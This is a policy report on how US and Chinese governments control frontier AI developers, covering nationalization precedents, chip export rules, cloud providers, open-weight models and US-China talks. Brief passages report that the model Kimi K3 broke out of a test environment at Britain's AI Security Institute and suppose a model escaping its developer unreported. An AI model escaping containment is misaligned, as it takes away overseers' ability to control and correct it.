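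The bill would commission a study of nationalization but would not authorise the government to carry it out. Its testing rules would have more immediate effect, requiring developers to take part in testing before they deploy an advanced model and to hand over material such as code and weights on request. Violations would carry fines of at least $1 million a day. Neither the bill nor Blackburn's draft has become law.

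Compensation would be the other obstacle, since courts usually require fair market value. Anthropic, at $1.5 trillion, and OpenAI, at $852 billion, would together cost about $2.35 trillion, about a third of annual federal spending. Google DeepMind would be harder to price because it is part of a much larger company. The government would also owe compensation if it took only the weights, because the Supreme Court held in 1984 that trade secrets can be property under the Fifth Amendment.

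### Four precedents

The United States has several times taken over industries it considered vital, or built them itself. The table lists the four cases most relevant to AI.

| | Railroads | Steel mills | Atomic bomb | Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Government control | December 1917 to March 1920 | April to June 1952 | From 1942 | From September 2008; still in place in 2025 |
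| Authority | A 1916 army funding law | None, the Supreme Court ruled | Wartime laws, then the Atomic Energy Act of 1946 | A housing law passed in July 2008 |
| Who owned the business | Shareholders | Shareholders | The government | Shareholders, with the Treasury entitled to 79.9% of the common stock |
| Who ran it | A federal railroad administration | The existing managers | Companies and universities under contract | New chief executives under a federal regulator |

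President Wilson took over the railroads because rival companies could not move war supplies efficiently. Freight cars were jammed around the eastern ports, and federal managers could run the lines as one system and share the equipment. This is the precedent for pooling AI companies' chips, which Berg and Ho considered. Wilson avoided the cost of buying the railroads by renting them. The government paid each company its average operating income over the previous three years. That formula would give Anthropic nothing, because it lost money for most of the past three years. A court would surely demand more for a company whose value lies in its expected growth, so renting might also be expensive.

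Truman's steel seizure seems a closer parallel to the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic, since in both cases the government feared losing a military supply during a conflict. But Truman wanted the mills to keep making the same steel, and the union was willing to work for the government. The Pentagon wanted a product that Anthropic had never sold, and some of the people who would have had to make it might have objected more strongly than the company's owners.

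The Manhattan Project shows how a state can own a technology while companies do much of the work. The chemical company DuPont built and ran the plutonium works at Hanford, Washington, for its costs plus a fee of one dollar. After the war, Congress kept the bomb's raw materials in government hands and made atomic research secret by default. A government AI project could similarly have private companies operate publicly owned data centres. But the bomb project had no successful industry to buy out and its main secrets were new, whereas several American companies already know how to train frontier models, as do Chinese developers who publish their weights.

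When Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, which buy and guarantee home loans, were close to collapse in 2008, their regulator took control of both, and the Treasury initially promised each up to $100 billion. Their boards consented, partly because the alternative was probably ruin. Of the four cases, this is the easiest to imagine happening to an AI developer. Anthropic's spending commitments depend on fast revenue growth, and if that growth stopped, its cloud suppliers would suffer too. jhallard describes such a bailout, in which the government guarantees a developer's computing bills and demands board seats in return. A failing developer would also be far cheaper for the government to acquire than a successful one. But Congress had created Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, investors had long assumed that the government stood behind them, and their main assets were mortgages, which remained valuable whoever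 ran the firms.

### Staff who can leave

Much of a frontier AI developer's value is in what a small number of researchers know, and those researchers could leave after a government seizure. A government that seizes a railroad or a mortgage company, by contrast, gets the track or the mortgages. Anthropic has a few thousand employees, while the wartime railroads had close to two million, so a few dozen departures could do far more damage at Anthropic than they could have done at the railroads.

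The government can't simply order researchers to stay in their jobs. The Thirteenth Amendment forbids forced labour, and although Congress can conscript people in an emergency, it has been wary of using the draft to keep an industry running. In 1946 Truman asked Congress to let him draft striking railroad workers. The House agreed, but the Senate refused. A conscripted researcher could still do slow or unimaginative work, and officials would struggle to distinguish it from the researcher's best effort.

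jhallard explains why researchers find it so easy to go. California doesn't enforce agreements that stop employees from joining a competitor, and many leading researchers are already rich enough not to need the job. In the essay's imagined takeover, people first work less hard and write more defensive memos. A few senior alignment researchers resign, then colleagues who joined for the money follow as the shares lose value. The government ends up controlling a company that is no longer at the frontier.

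This thought experiment comes from someone inside the industry, and every step goes badly for the government. But real events support parts of it. When OpenAI's board dismissed Altman in November 2023, more than 700 of roughly 770 employees threatened to leave, and he was back within days. Meta has offered individual researchers pay worth tens of millions of dollars and still trails the three leading developers, which suggests money alone isn't enough to rebuild a team.

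A government could make leaving less attractive to researchers. If it took over all the leading developers at once, they would have few American rivals to join, and export controls would restrict what they could take abroad. It could keep paying market salaries, as the Manhattan Project's contractors did for some of their staff. Some who would resign in peacetime might also stay during a war. Many of the scientists at Los Alamos, where the atomic bomb was designed, left soon after the Second World War ended.

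How much staff departures matter also depends on why the government wants control. A government needs the staff if it wants to lead the world in AI. If it only wants to stop a dangerous training run, controlling the data centre could be enough, and losing the staff would do it little harm.

Progress in AI may weaken the researchers' position as well. Claude already writes most of Anthropic's code. If models come to do most of the research too, whoever holds the weights and chips will have most of what a developer needs, and the threat of mass resignation will deter a takeover less than it would today.

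## Chips, cloud providers and open-weight models

Developers depend on chips, data centres and electricity, and whoever supplies these can slow a developer down without owning a stake in it. Governments can put pressure on those suppliers. Open-weight models weaken this control, because once anyone can copy a model, neither its developer nor a government can limit who uses it.

### Why few companies can make the chips

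Nvidia designs most AI chips, and TSMC makes them. TSMC prints the finest circuits with machines from one Dutch company, ASML. A laser hits about 50,000 droplets of molten tin a second to produce extreme ultraviolet light, which can draw lines too fine for ordinary light. ASML spent about two decades developing the process, and nobody else sells such machines. AI processors also need stacks of fast memory, nearly all of it from SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron. A new chipmaker would need a factory costing $20 billion or more, and then years of practice before most of its chips worked.

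The Netherlands licenses ASML's exports. The United States claims authority over many chips made abroad with American equipment or software. The Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC uses such tools, so Washington can tell it which customers to refuse. Chips are easier to control this way than the encryption programs of the 1990s were, because nobody can copy a chip the way they can copy software, and a frontier developer needs many thousands of chips.

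### Export rules from 2025 to November 2026

The Biden administration tried to use this position worldwide. Its "diffusion rule" of January 2025 required licences for advanced chips and for the weights of some closed models (FedScoop, *Biden administration unveils export controls on AI models, chips*). Nvidia complained that the rule would cover technology already found in gaming PCs. In May 2025 the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule.

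A narrower measure, also from January 2025, lasted longer. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) set checks for chip factories and companies that package chips, making it harder for a Chinese designer to order processors through a front company.

Until this November, exporters needed a licence to send advanced chips to about 40 countries, or to any company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in China or another restricted country, according to Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026). But a Chinese company could rent the same chips in a Malaysian data centre without taking possession of them, and the Commerce Department's earlier guidance had treated rented computing as a service outside the export rules.

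A new rule, in force since 19 November 2026, closes much of that gap. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that a supplier now needs a licence if it knows its chips are going to a data centre, anywhere in the world, that gives such a company more than 12 million units of "total processing performance". This measure combines a chip's speed with the size of the numbers it handles. Twelve million units is the equivalent of about 750 Nvidia H100 chips, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026).

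That limit still lets a Chinese company rent enough chips for experiments, but not enough to train a leading model quickly. An H100 can perform about 10¹⁵ operations a second, and training might use 40% of that, so 750 chips would manage about 3 × 10¹⁷ a second. At that rate, it would take just over a year to train DeepSeek V4-Pro, a Chinese open-weight model that the research group Epoch AI estimates took 9.7 × 10²⁴ operations. It would take more than 50 years to train xAI's Grok 4, which took 5 × 10²⁶ by Epoch's more speculative estimate. Renting smaller amounts in several places would not avoid the limit if the data centres shared a workload, because the rule adds them together.

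The rule also covers chips already installed abroad. A foreign data centre that later takes on a large Chinese customer will need permission, and those already serving one have until mid-February 2027 to get it. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) warns that if a data centre won't provide information about its customers, the rule presumes the supplier knew of the forbidden use. In effect, Commerce has made chip suppliers and foreign data centres check customers on its behalf.

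The rule's legal basis is uncertain because Congress has not passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would clearly authorise it. The bureau announced that the Treasury and the National Security Council had directed and written the rule. WilmerHale takes this announcement as a sign of disagreement within the government.

Export controls give the US government little control over models that American companies train in the United States, because chips that stay in the country need no export licence. Domestically, they mostly protect American developers from foreign competition, and OpenAI supports a push in Congress for tighter limits on China, according to Tom's Hardware.

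The government gains more influence when a developer wants to build abroad. The November rule requires licences for chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, though companies with American headquarters are exempt if they report monthly. In the United Arab Emirates, where OpenAI has planned a large data centre campus, the exception covers only entities the US government has approved in advance, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026). The rule also removed the unenforced control on model weights. Commerce now has no standing rule for weights, but it can still send a developer a letter like the one it sent Anthropic in June.

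### Cloud providers as gatekeepers

Developers mostly rent chips from cloud providers such as Amazon, Microsoft and Google. To run its own, a developer would need tens of billions of dollars long before the model earned anything, along with power contracts and engineers who can keep a hundred thousand chips working together. The cloud providers already have all of this. They decide who gets scarce capacity, write the terms of use, and often sell the developer's models to their own business customers.

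The Cairo Review suggests that cloud providers could become "quasi-regulators" of frontier AI, and Amazon's warning about Fable 5 made that possibility more concrete. A cloud provider can also cut off service. In January 2021, Amazon stopped hosting the social network Parler over violent posts, with about a day's notice. Parler was offline for a month, and a judge refused to order Amazon to restore its service. Dropping Anthropic, one of Amazon's largest customers, would cost Amazon far more, so it is more likely to raise concerns privately with officials.

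Amazon and Google each host Claude, own part of Anthropic and sell competing models. A host might report a danger because it is real, because it fears for its own government contracts, or because it wants to reduce a rival's sales. A public regulator normally has to give reasons that a court can examine, but a host doesn't. Federal Trade Commission staff reported in January 2025 that some of these partnerships gave the cloud company consultation rights and access to sensitive information about the developer, and required the developer to spend much of the investment on the investor's cloud.

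Developers have reduced their dependence on any one cloud provider. Microsoft was OpenAI's exclusive provider until January 2025, and OpenAI has since signed large contracts with Oracle and Amazon. Anthropic uses chips designed by Amazon and Google as well as Nvidia's. Moving a training run between different chips requires rewriting software, but a developer with several providers can keep operating if it loses one.

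Using several hosts offers less protection against a government, because the large hosts are all American companies that sell to federal agencies. In January 2024 the Commerce Department proposed making American cloud companies verify foreign customers and report when those customers trained powerful models, but it did not finish the rule before Biden left office. If a similar rule covered domestic customers, officials would learn about large training runs while they were under way, but this would probably need a new law.

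### Power, land and local votes

The federal government has less control over where data centres go. In most of the country, local governments decide on zoning, state-regulated utilities decide when to connect new customers, and state or county agencies issue air permits for on-site gas generators. A 2025 Texas law also lets the grid operator cut off large new data centres during a power emergency.

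The federal government can offer land, faster environmental reviews and loans. In July 2025 the Energy Department chose four of its own sites for AI data centres, including Oak Ridge in Tennessee. The government can attach conditions to leases on its land. Biden's January 2025 order would have required developers on federal sites to assess the national security implications of the models they trained. Trump revoked that order, but a later president could set similar terms, which would also cover models that developers never released.

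On 3 November 2026, voters opposed data centres in local ballots, although both the US government and AI developers want them built. Opponents often cite electricity bills, water use and air pollution.

These votes let towns block a data centre but not control what runs in it, so a town can't permit one for customer service and forbid one for recursive self-improvement. A developer it turns away can look elsewhere, but if enough towns refuse, developers will have more reason to build on federal land or overseas. Either move would make them more dependent on Washington, because they would need a federal lease or, in many countries, an export licence.

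### How far open models trail

All these forms of control weaken when a comparable model is free to download. Tech.eu's *Open AI closes the gap as Europe bets on sovereignty and infrastructure* (2026) reports that the strongest open-weight models are overwhelmingly Chinese. These models trail the best closed models by months.

Epoch combines many tests into one score. For each day from January to late May 2026, it found the most recent date when the best model of any kind was not significantly better than that day's best open model. The average lag was four months. This method favors open models, since it counts one as having caught up if it scores higher in just 5% of statistical resamplings. When Epoch instead required the open model to have the higher score, the lag grew to six months.

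Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) instead used METR's measurements of the longest tasks, in human working time, that a model can complete with a 50% success rate. It put the lag at about 4.4 months in September, which means that the best closed model could handle tasks about 1.74 times as long as the best open one could. It also found that task length was doubling every 3.9 months for open models and every 5.5 months for closed ones. At those rates open models would catch up in about 11 months, but that is a poor forecast if they advance partly by learning from closed models' answers, because a developer can't overtake a rival by copying it.

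Government testers have focused more on hacking. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), compared models on 70 short tasks and on simulated attacks against whole networks. CAISI has kept publishing assessments of Chinese models. Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation* summarises one of them. Another, from CAISI's parent agency (NIST, 2026), covers Z.ai's GLM-5.2 and warns that people who run an open-weight model on their own machines can get round its safeguards. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists a later hacking comparison.

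| Source and date (2026) | Models and ability tested | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, May | Best open models, general ability | 4 months; 6 on the stricter test |
| CAISI, reported by Digital Watch, May | DeepSeek V4, general ability | About 8 months |
| AISI, July | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, hacking | 4 to 7 months |
| Mozilla, September | Best open models, length of task | About 4.4 months |
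| Epoch AI, October | GLM-5.3, hacking | 6 to 7 months |

Four to eight months is a fair range, but whether the gap is shrinking depends on the test. AISI measured a lag of 6 to 10 months in hacking through most of 2025, so open models have since gained ground on its tests. On Epoch's general measure, the lag grew from an average of three months between 2023 and October 2025 to four in early 2026. Averages also hide how open models perform on the hardest problems. When British and American testers examined Kimi K3, then the best open model at hacking, it failed the most difficult attacks and trailed the leading American models by a wide margin, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*.

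The true gap is probably wider than most of these figures. Epoch notes that open models tend to do worse on private tests, and that closed developers don't always release their best models. Because the comparisons leave out those unreleased models, they offer little reassurance to a government worried about what happens inside OpenAI or Anthropic.

### Why controls wear out

Controls on computing power work best when a dangerous ability takes a great deal of it, but Epoch's estimates show that the amount needed can fall quickly. Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model from January 2026, scored 148 on Epoch's index, close to the 150 of OpenAI's GPT-5 from the previous August. It apparently took about one eleventh as much computing power to train, although the figure for GPT-5 is speculative. Neither Kimi K2.5 nor DeepSeek V4-Pro reaches the 10²⁵ operations at which EU law presumes systemic risk. The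 European Commission can designate a smaller model as posing systemic risk, but only if it knows about the model.

A fixed limit on chips becomes less effective over time in the same way. If the computing needed for a given ability falls by two thirds every year, the 750 rented chips that would take a year to train a model like DeepSeek V4-Pro today would take four months next year and about six weeks the year after. A government can keep lowering the limit, but each time it has to monitor more customers who use chips for ordinary business.

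Models are also getting cheaper to use. Mozilla found that costs had fallen by a factor of up to 50 in three years. AISI paid about $85 to run Claude Opus 4.5 through one of its simulated network attacks and estimated a cost of $1.19 for DeepSeek V4-Pro, which didn't get as far. Epoch found in 2025 that models small enough to run on a home computer's graphics card matched frontier models from a year earlier or less.

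Cheap open models have not yet cost the developers of closed models much revenue. Mozilla estimates that open models account for about a third of use but only 4% of revenue. They matter more as an alternative for foreign customers who fear another cut-off like the suspension of Fable 5.

### How long Mythos stayed scarce

Anthropic's decision to withhold Mythos from the public shows how long a restriction can delay wide access to similar capabilities. The company announced Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 and gave only selected organisations access. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported that Z.ai presented GLM-5.3 on 14 August but held back the weights for two weeks to strengthen its safeguards, because the model was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws. Anyone could download the weights from 28 August, according to KIberblick's *GLM-5.3*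 (2026).

The 143 days from 7 April to 28 August include a 14-day delay by Z.ai. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026), written by employees of Z.ai's competitor Anthropic, treats the 28 August release as the end of the head start. Epoch later found GLM-5.3 level with closed models from six to seven months earlier, before Mythos, which suggests the head start may not have ended then. If that lag holds, an open model would match Mythos in October or early November, after 26 to 30 weeks rather than 20.

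Selling access ended the scarcity sooner, when OpenAI released GPT-5.5 on 23 April, 16 days after the Mythos announcement. AISI recorded some of its largest jumps in hacking ability with these two models. OpenAI could still monitor GPT-5.5's users and ban them, which nobody can do once a model's weights are public. Running the open-weight GLM-5.3 takes at least 217 gigabytes of memory, far more than an ordinary PC has, but a criminal group can rent a suitable machine.

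The 20 weeks were useful, because Anthropic's partners found more than 10,000 flaws in critical software, as Fasano and colleagues report. But users are safe only once they install the fixes, and attackers can learn from a published fix where the flaw was. In October Epoch reported that GLM-5.3 had turned fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before the updates reached users, for about $1,000 each.

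A lead this short also limits how long a government can hold up a release. A 30-day review takes up about a fifth of the 143 days, and the 90-day waiting period Amodei has suggested for internal use would take up more than three fifths. Developers will resist such delays more strongly if an unrestricted foreign model can overtake them in the meantime.

Open models also help defenders. Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help protect itself during OpenAI's accidental break-in, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. Mozilla reports that Washington debated a ban on open weights in the summer of 2026 and decided against it. A ban could have stopped American companies from publishing or using such models, but it could not have recalled the copies already abroad. Once the strongest open models are released, no one can stop them from spreading,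 and the decision to release them belongs to Chinese developers and the government that supervises them.

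## How China directs its AI developers

Most of those Chinese developers are private companies. DeepSeek grew out of a hedge fund, Alibaba is a listed online retailer with a large cloud business, and Moonshot AI, which makes the Kimi models, is a start-up funded by venture investors. The Chinese government could seize any of them more easily than Washington could seize Anthropic, because Chinese courts work under Communist Party leadership and would not block a seizure as the Supreme Court blocked Truman's seizure of the steel mills. The government has left them in private hands, partly because it can already influence most of what they do.

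### Registration and security reviews

Since August 2023, companies have had to register most generative AI services with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, before offering them to the Chinese public. The company first tests its own model. It writes at least 500 questions that the model should refuse, many of them political, and the model has to refuse at least 95% of them. It also writes at least 500 questions that the model should answer, on subjects such as Chinese history and culture, and the model may refuse no more than 5% of them. The regulator had registered 346 services by the end of March 2025.

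Registration lets officials block a model's release within China, a power no US agency has, and gives them considerable influence over the model's values. It gives them much less influence over training and internal use, because the 2023 rules exempt models that a company develops but doesn't offer to the public.

The same regulator reviews the security of data and equipment. In July 2025 it summoned Nvidia to answer questions about possible backdoors in its H20 chip. No comparable review of a leading Chinese model developer is publicly known. But developers know that a review can lead to a large fine, because the ride-hailing company Didi paid about 8 billion yuan ($1.2 billion) in 2022 after one.

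### Chips, contracts and shares

The government can also decide whose chips developers use. Reuters reported in November 2025 that officials had told state-funded data centres to use only Chinese AI chips, and to remove foreign ones if construction was less than 30% complete. The Cairo Review notes that China's latest five-year plan provides for the government to buy computing services and to monitor and allocate computing capacity nationally. A developer that needs this capacity has a strong reason to stay on good terms with officials.

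Chinese government bodies also influence AI developers as customers. In February 2025 the Futian district of Shenzhen began using 70 "digital employees" that run on DeepSeek's model to handle its paperwork. Beijing also uses procurement against foreign companies. In June 2026 it imposed government purchasing measures on 46 American companies, according to China's Commerce Ministry (MOFCOM, 2026).

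State investors own parts of some developers. Zhipu, now called Z.ai, raised over 1 billion yuan in March 2025 from investors that included funds backed by the city of Hangzhou. A state investor has held 1% of a ByteDance subsidiary since 2021 and can appoint one of the subsidiary's three directors, an arrangement much like a golden share. China set up a national AI fund of about 60 billion yuan in January 2025. An industry ministry official quoted in TRT Haber's *Çin'in yapay zeka endüstrisinin büyüklüğü 180 milyar doları aştı* said the ministry would use the fund to attract private investment.

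The Communist Party has organisations inside private firms. A law on the private economy, in force since May 2025, gives them a role in "political guidance". This gives the party a channel to management, but there is no well-documented case of a party organisation deciding whether a developer could release a model.

### Limits on travel, investment and exports

In May 2026 Bloomberg reported that people doing advanced AI work at private companies, including Alibaba and DeepSeek, now needed official approval to travel abroad (Bloomberg Law, *China Expands Travel Curbs to Top AI Talent at Private Firms*, 2026). Beijing had long imposed such limits on academics and executives of state-owned companies, but Fortune (2026) points out that extending them to private firms was new. Investment rules in force since July also restrict sending technical staff abroad in connection with banned exports,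 according to the Australian Institute of International Affairs' *Why Open Societies Need an AI Talent Strategy*.

China's government applies similar scrutiny to foreign money. In January 2026 the Commerce Ministry began examining Meta's purchase of Manus, an AI company founded in China that had moved to Singapore. The Next Web's *China extends AI travel curbs from DeepSeek to other private firms* reports that in late April China's main planning agency and several other bodies gave leading developers, including Moonshot and ByteDance, instructions about American investment.

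On 16 October the government proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies. It would ban exports of six and require licences for the other 17. According to the law firm Jincheng Tongda & Neal (2026), controls could apply to a large model's core technology, including its weights and important parts of its source code, if the model took at least 10²⁶ operations to train, has at least two trillion parameters, or counts as world-leading. DeepSeek V4-Pro took about a tenth of that computing power by Epoch's estimate, so officials would probably rely on the world-leading test, which gives them the most discretion. The draft would also ban exports of models trained on "core data", the category China considers most vital to national security.

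The restriction applies to moving the technology itself abroad, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). Foreigners could still use the controlled models through apps and websites, or connect their own software to them. By contrast, the June order against Anthropic cut off foreign users of a model whose weights had never left the company.

The draft would also allow open-weight releases by giving developers an automatic licence to publish a model. Global Times' *The 'technology export barriers' label cannot be pinned on China* describes this licence as "immediate approval upon filing". If officials apply it that way, they would learn of a release but could not easily stop it. Banned technology, which includes AI for generating malicious code, would not qualify. Consultation on the draft closed on 15 November, but a duty to register some transfers,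 such as licensing weights to a foreign company, took effect on the day of the announcement.

### Why Beijing steers

The Cairo Review, writing in June 2026, calls this system "state steering". Its explanation is that frontier AI needs elite engineers, commercial customers and freedom to experiment, and a takeover would put all three at risk. Officials can order a company to cooperate, but they can't order it to have good ideas. The essay expects Beijing to consider harder measures under five conditions:

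1. A single developer becomes indispensable and resists state guidance.
2. A model causes a serious safety or political incident.
3. War or an acute crisis breaks out, for example over Taiwan.
4. American or allied developers cross a dangerous threshold while China depends on private firms whose incentives don't match the state's.
5. Beijing loses control of computing capacity, for example because developers train on foreign clouds.

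Even then, it expects tighter licensing, compulsory government access or limits on foreign use before any formal seizure.

Events since June mostly fit the essay's prediction. Conditions two, four and five have each been partly met. In October the security company CrowdStrike said hackers had used DeepSeek's model against organisations in 14 countries. Anthropic's Mythos worried Beijing, and Chinese companies were renting chips abroad until the US rule of November. The government responded with talks and draft rules, the kinds of milder measures the essay predicted. In July officials discussed limiting foreign access to the best Chinese models, including unreleased ones, with Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai, and the October proposal followed. These events are not a hard test of the prediction, because none of the conditions has been met in full.

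DeepSeek provides the best evidence that government steering can delay a developer's work. The Financial Times reported in August 2025 that officials had encouraged the company to train its next model on Huawei's chips, that the training runs failed, and that DeepSeek went back to Nvidia's chips for training, which delayed the model. DeepSeek is now trying Huawei's chips again for its next flagship models, according to Gulf News' *China warns US against imposing a 'technological iron curtain' through export curbs*. The government influenced DeepSeek's most important technical choice without owning the company.

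Alibaba already knew that resisting the government can bring penalties. Regulators stopped the stock market listing of its affiliate Ant Group in November 2020, days after its founder, Jack Ma, criticised them in public, and fined Alibaba 18.2 billion yuan the following April. Alibaba remained in private hands, and Xi invited Ma to a meeting with business leaders in February 2025. Ding and Anderson report in *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban* that, after the export proposal, Alibaba released its latest flagship Qwen model without the weights. It may not have done so to comply, since it had already kept some of its largest models closed when it had commercial reasons to.

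Moonshot's behaviour is easier to connect to the state. It reduced the hacking abilities of Kimi K3.1 Pro after the government proposed banning exports of such technology, and Tencent did the same with Hy4, although no final rule yet required either change. Moonshot also had a safety reason, because an earlier model, Kimi K3, had broken out of a test environment at Britain's AI Security Institute. American developers have made similar choices without an export ban, so the timing suggests government influence but doesn't prove it.

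The travel limits complicate the essay's argument about talent. If researchers can't leave the country, a takeover would drive fewer of them away, which weakens the main deterrent to seizure. They could still work less hard or move to a field that officials consider less sensitive. The limits also make China less attractive to Chinese researchers who are now abroad, and developers need some of them to come home.

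### How rivalry shifts control

The Cairo Review warns mainly that each government mistakes the other's supervision of AI developers for militarization. Anthropic has placed engineers inside the National Security Agency to help with hacking operations against China. Chinese analysts take this, and the Pentagon's treatment of Anthropic, as proof that Washington will put national security ahead of a developer's values. American analysts often regard Chinese developers as effectively nationalized.

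The essay finds no evidence that Chinese developers are deeply involved in military work. Reuters reported in October 2025 that Chinese military purchasing documents mentioned DeepSeek, but the military can download DeepSeek's open-weight models without the company's help. Military use of DeepSeek is therefore weaker evidence of a partnership than engineers working inside an intelligence agency.

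These suspicions have already led to rules. China's procurement measures of June 2026 were retaliation for an American decision to add more Chinese firms to a list of "Chinese military companies". On 8 September three US security agencies accused Chinese developers of copying American models through "industrial-scale" distillation and recommended defences to American companies, according to MOFCOM's *Ministry of Commerce spokesperson responds to US cybersecurity advisory* (2026). A developer that follows this advice has to watch its customers more closely and will probably share more of what it finds with the government.

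US chip controls also make Chinese developers more dependent on their own government. Alibaba and Tencent told investors in November that the country's developers would increasingly have to rely on Chinese chips. Those chips are scarce, and Beijing has far more influence over who gets them than over a data centre in Malaysia.

In the United States, rivalry with China has given officials a reason to decide who may use a model, but also a reason to leave the pace of development to the companies. Fear of China supported the export order against Fable 5 and the limits on who can rent chips. Trump also cited China when he asked developers not to slow down, according to Mint's *US-China set up SI Dialogue to discuss AI incidents*.

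### What Trump and Xi agreed

Trump and Xi met three times between May and November 2026 and planned a fourth meeting in December.

| Meeting (2026) | Agreement on AI | How it became public |
|---|---|---|
| May, Beijing | The two governments will hold talks on AI | Chinese foreign ministry statement |
| September, Washington | A regular dialogue and a channel for reporting AI incidents | Statements from both governments |
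| November, Shenzhen | Humans will stay involved in military decisions that use AI | A television interview with the US treasury secretary |

China and the US held their first AI dialogue in September, as part of trade talks, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Vice Premier He Lifeng led it. United Daily News, a Taiwanese newspaper, reported that the two sides had set the next round for 27 November. Neither government appears to have published results from that round.

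Trump kept the September agreement narrow. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* quotes him telling reporters that the United States is "not going to be putting on brakes". He also did not want to share technology while America was ahead. VOA's *Trump–Xi talks to test progress on trade, SI and strategic stability* (2026) notes that when Bessent described the incident channel on 10 November, he did not say whether it was working yet.

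The Shenzhen understanding appears in no written statement from the talks, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. In an interview quoted in The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, Bessent said that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" that super intelligence makes, but also that "no major military operation" should begin without a human involved. Read literally, the first statement would cover a weapon's choice of target, much like the limit Anthropic wanted from the Pentagon. The second might cover only the decision to start an operation. Without a published text, outsiders can't tell which version the two leaders accepted.

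### Whether a deal would strengthen states

A channel for the US and China to tell each other about AI incidents would probably strengthen the US government more than the Chinese one. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, said both countries would first need to require large AI companies at home to report serious incidents, then agree on a threshold for telling each other. He suggested that one trigger could be an AI agent breaking into computers in either country.

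China already has part of this system. Since November 2025, companies that run computer networks have had to report serious cybersecurity incidents to the authorities, usually within four hours. The United States has no federal equivalent for frontier developers, so a president who wanted reliable reports from them would need a new law or the companies' continued goodwill. If OpenAI did not tell the US government that a model had escaped, the government could not warn China.

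Agreements about releases would go further. Bessent expects the two sides to exchange "best practices" for testing models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Gilad Abiri, writing in the Chinese business publication Caixin, proposes that they discuss what developers must do before releasing a system. Exchanging practices would leave legal powers unchanged, but a shared minimum standard would require the US government to make testing compulsory, which is now voluntary. Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, has suggested an international body modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, possibly with China as a member. If it worked like the nuclear agency, its inspectors would need access to data centres that developers now control.

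A deal could also weaken the case for state control. Officials in both countries justify travel limits, export orders and secret reviews partly by pointing to what the other side might do, and a working channel would give them less reason to assume the worst. But to have that effect, a deal would have to cover much more than incidents. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a former National Security Council official, thinks September's modest results may be close to the most the current relationship allows.

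## Arguments about who should decide

Whatever the United States and China agree, each country still has to decide how much control its own government should have. American officials gained most of their influence over developers in 2026 by using legal powers they already had, with little public debate about whether they should. Supporters of public control appeal to democracy, safety and fairness, while opponents worry that it would hinder innovation and concentrate too much power. These arguments apply to different decisions, so a good argument for sharing a developer's profits may not justify controlling its research.

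### Democratic authority

A few executives whom the public did not choose decide what values to train into models that more than a billion people use. *Architecture Without an Architect?* (2026), an essay on global AI governance, describes a shift of power from public to private hands. *Corporations Constitute Intelligence* (2026) raises the same concern about the document in which Anthropic explains how it wants Claude to behave. It grants that Anthropic took the task seriously and published its reasoning, but argues that explaining a decision doesn't give a company the authority to make it. It suggests that citizens help draft such documents. Anthropic tried something similar in 2023, when it trained a test model on principles that about 1,000 Americans had helped write.

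Emil Michael made the military version of the argument during the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic. In an interview quoted in Reason's *How to Make Sure AI Doesn't Spy on Us* (2026), he complained about depending on a supplier "who wants to insert their policy preferences in the middle of an operation".

But control by an elected president isn't the same as democratic control. The Commerce Department took Fable 5 away from its users through a confidential letter, under powers that Congress had never clearly extended to AI models. The law also sets few limits on what officials may do with a model once they have it. The technology newsletter Platformer argued that if Anthropic gave in, nothing would stop the Pentagon from using Claude for the surveillance the company feared. Three large unions had already sued two federal departments in October 2025, alleging that the government was using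 AI to monitor people for their political views.

American elections also leave out most of the people affected. *Is Singapore ready for an AI outage?* (Lee, 2026), published eleven days after the Fable 5 order, describes a bank customer abroad whose AI assistant stops working halfway through checking a suspicious transaction. *Canada Needs Nationalized, Public AI* (Schneier, 2026) argues that Canada should build its own public model, partly because OpenAI coordinates its programme for foreign governments with Washington. Moving a decision from OpenAI to the White House would still leave it with foreigners who are not accountable to Canadians.

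The democratic argument is strongest when a legislature has granted the power, officials give reasons, and the people affected can challenge them. *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (2026) proposes much the same, calling for binding legal limits on the rules companies set for their models and ways for the public to contest those rules. A safety review under a published statute could meet that standard. The June letter did not meet it, and the companies' own safety policies don't either. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) finds that these policies fail on legitimacy because nobody outside the companies authorised them.

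### Ending the race between companies

Even some developers see advantages in a single public project. Sam Altman said in March 2026 that it "might be better if building AGI were a government project", according to Futurism's *Insiders Afraid the Government Will Nationalize the AI Industry*. AGI (artificial general intelligence) usually means AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can. A company that slows down alone loses customers to its rivals, and *Who Can Say No?* (2026) points out that an agreement among the frontier laboratories doesn't bind those outside it. A government, however, could order every developer in its country to stop on the same day. If it merged them, they would have no domestic competitors.

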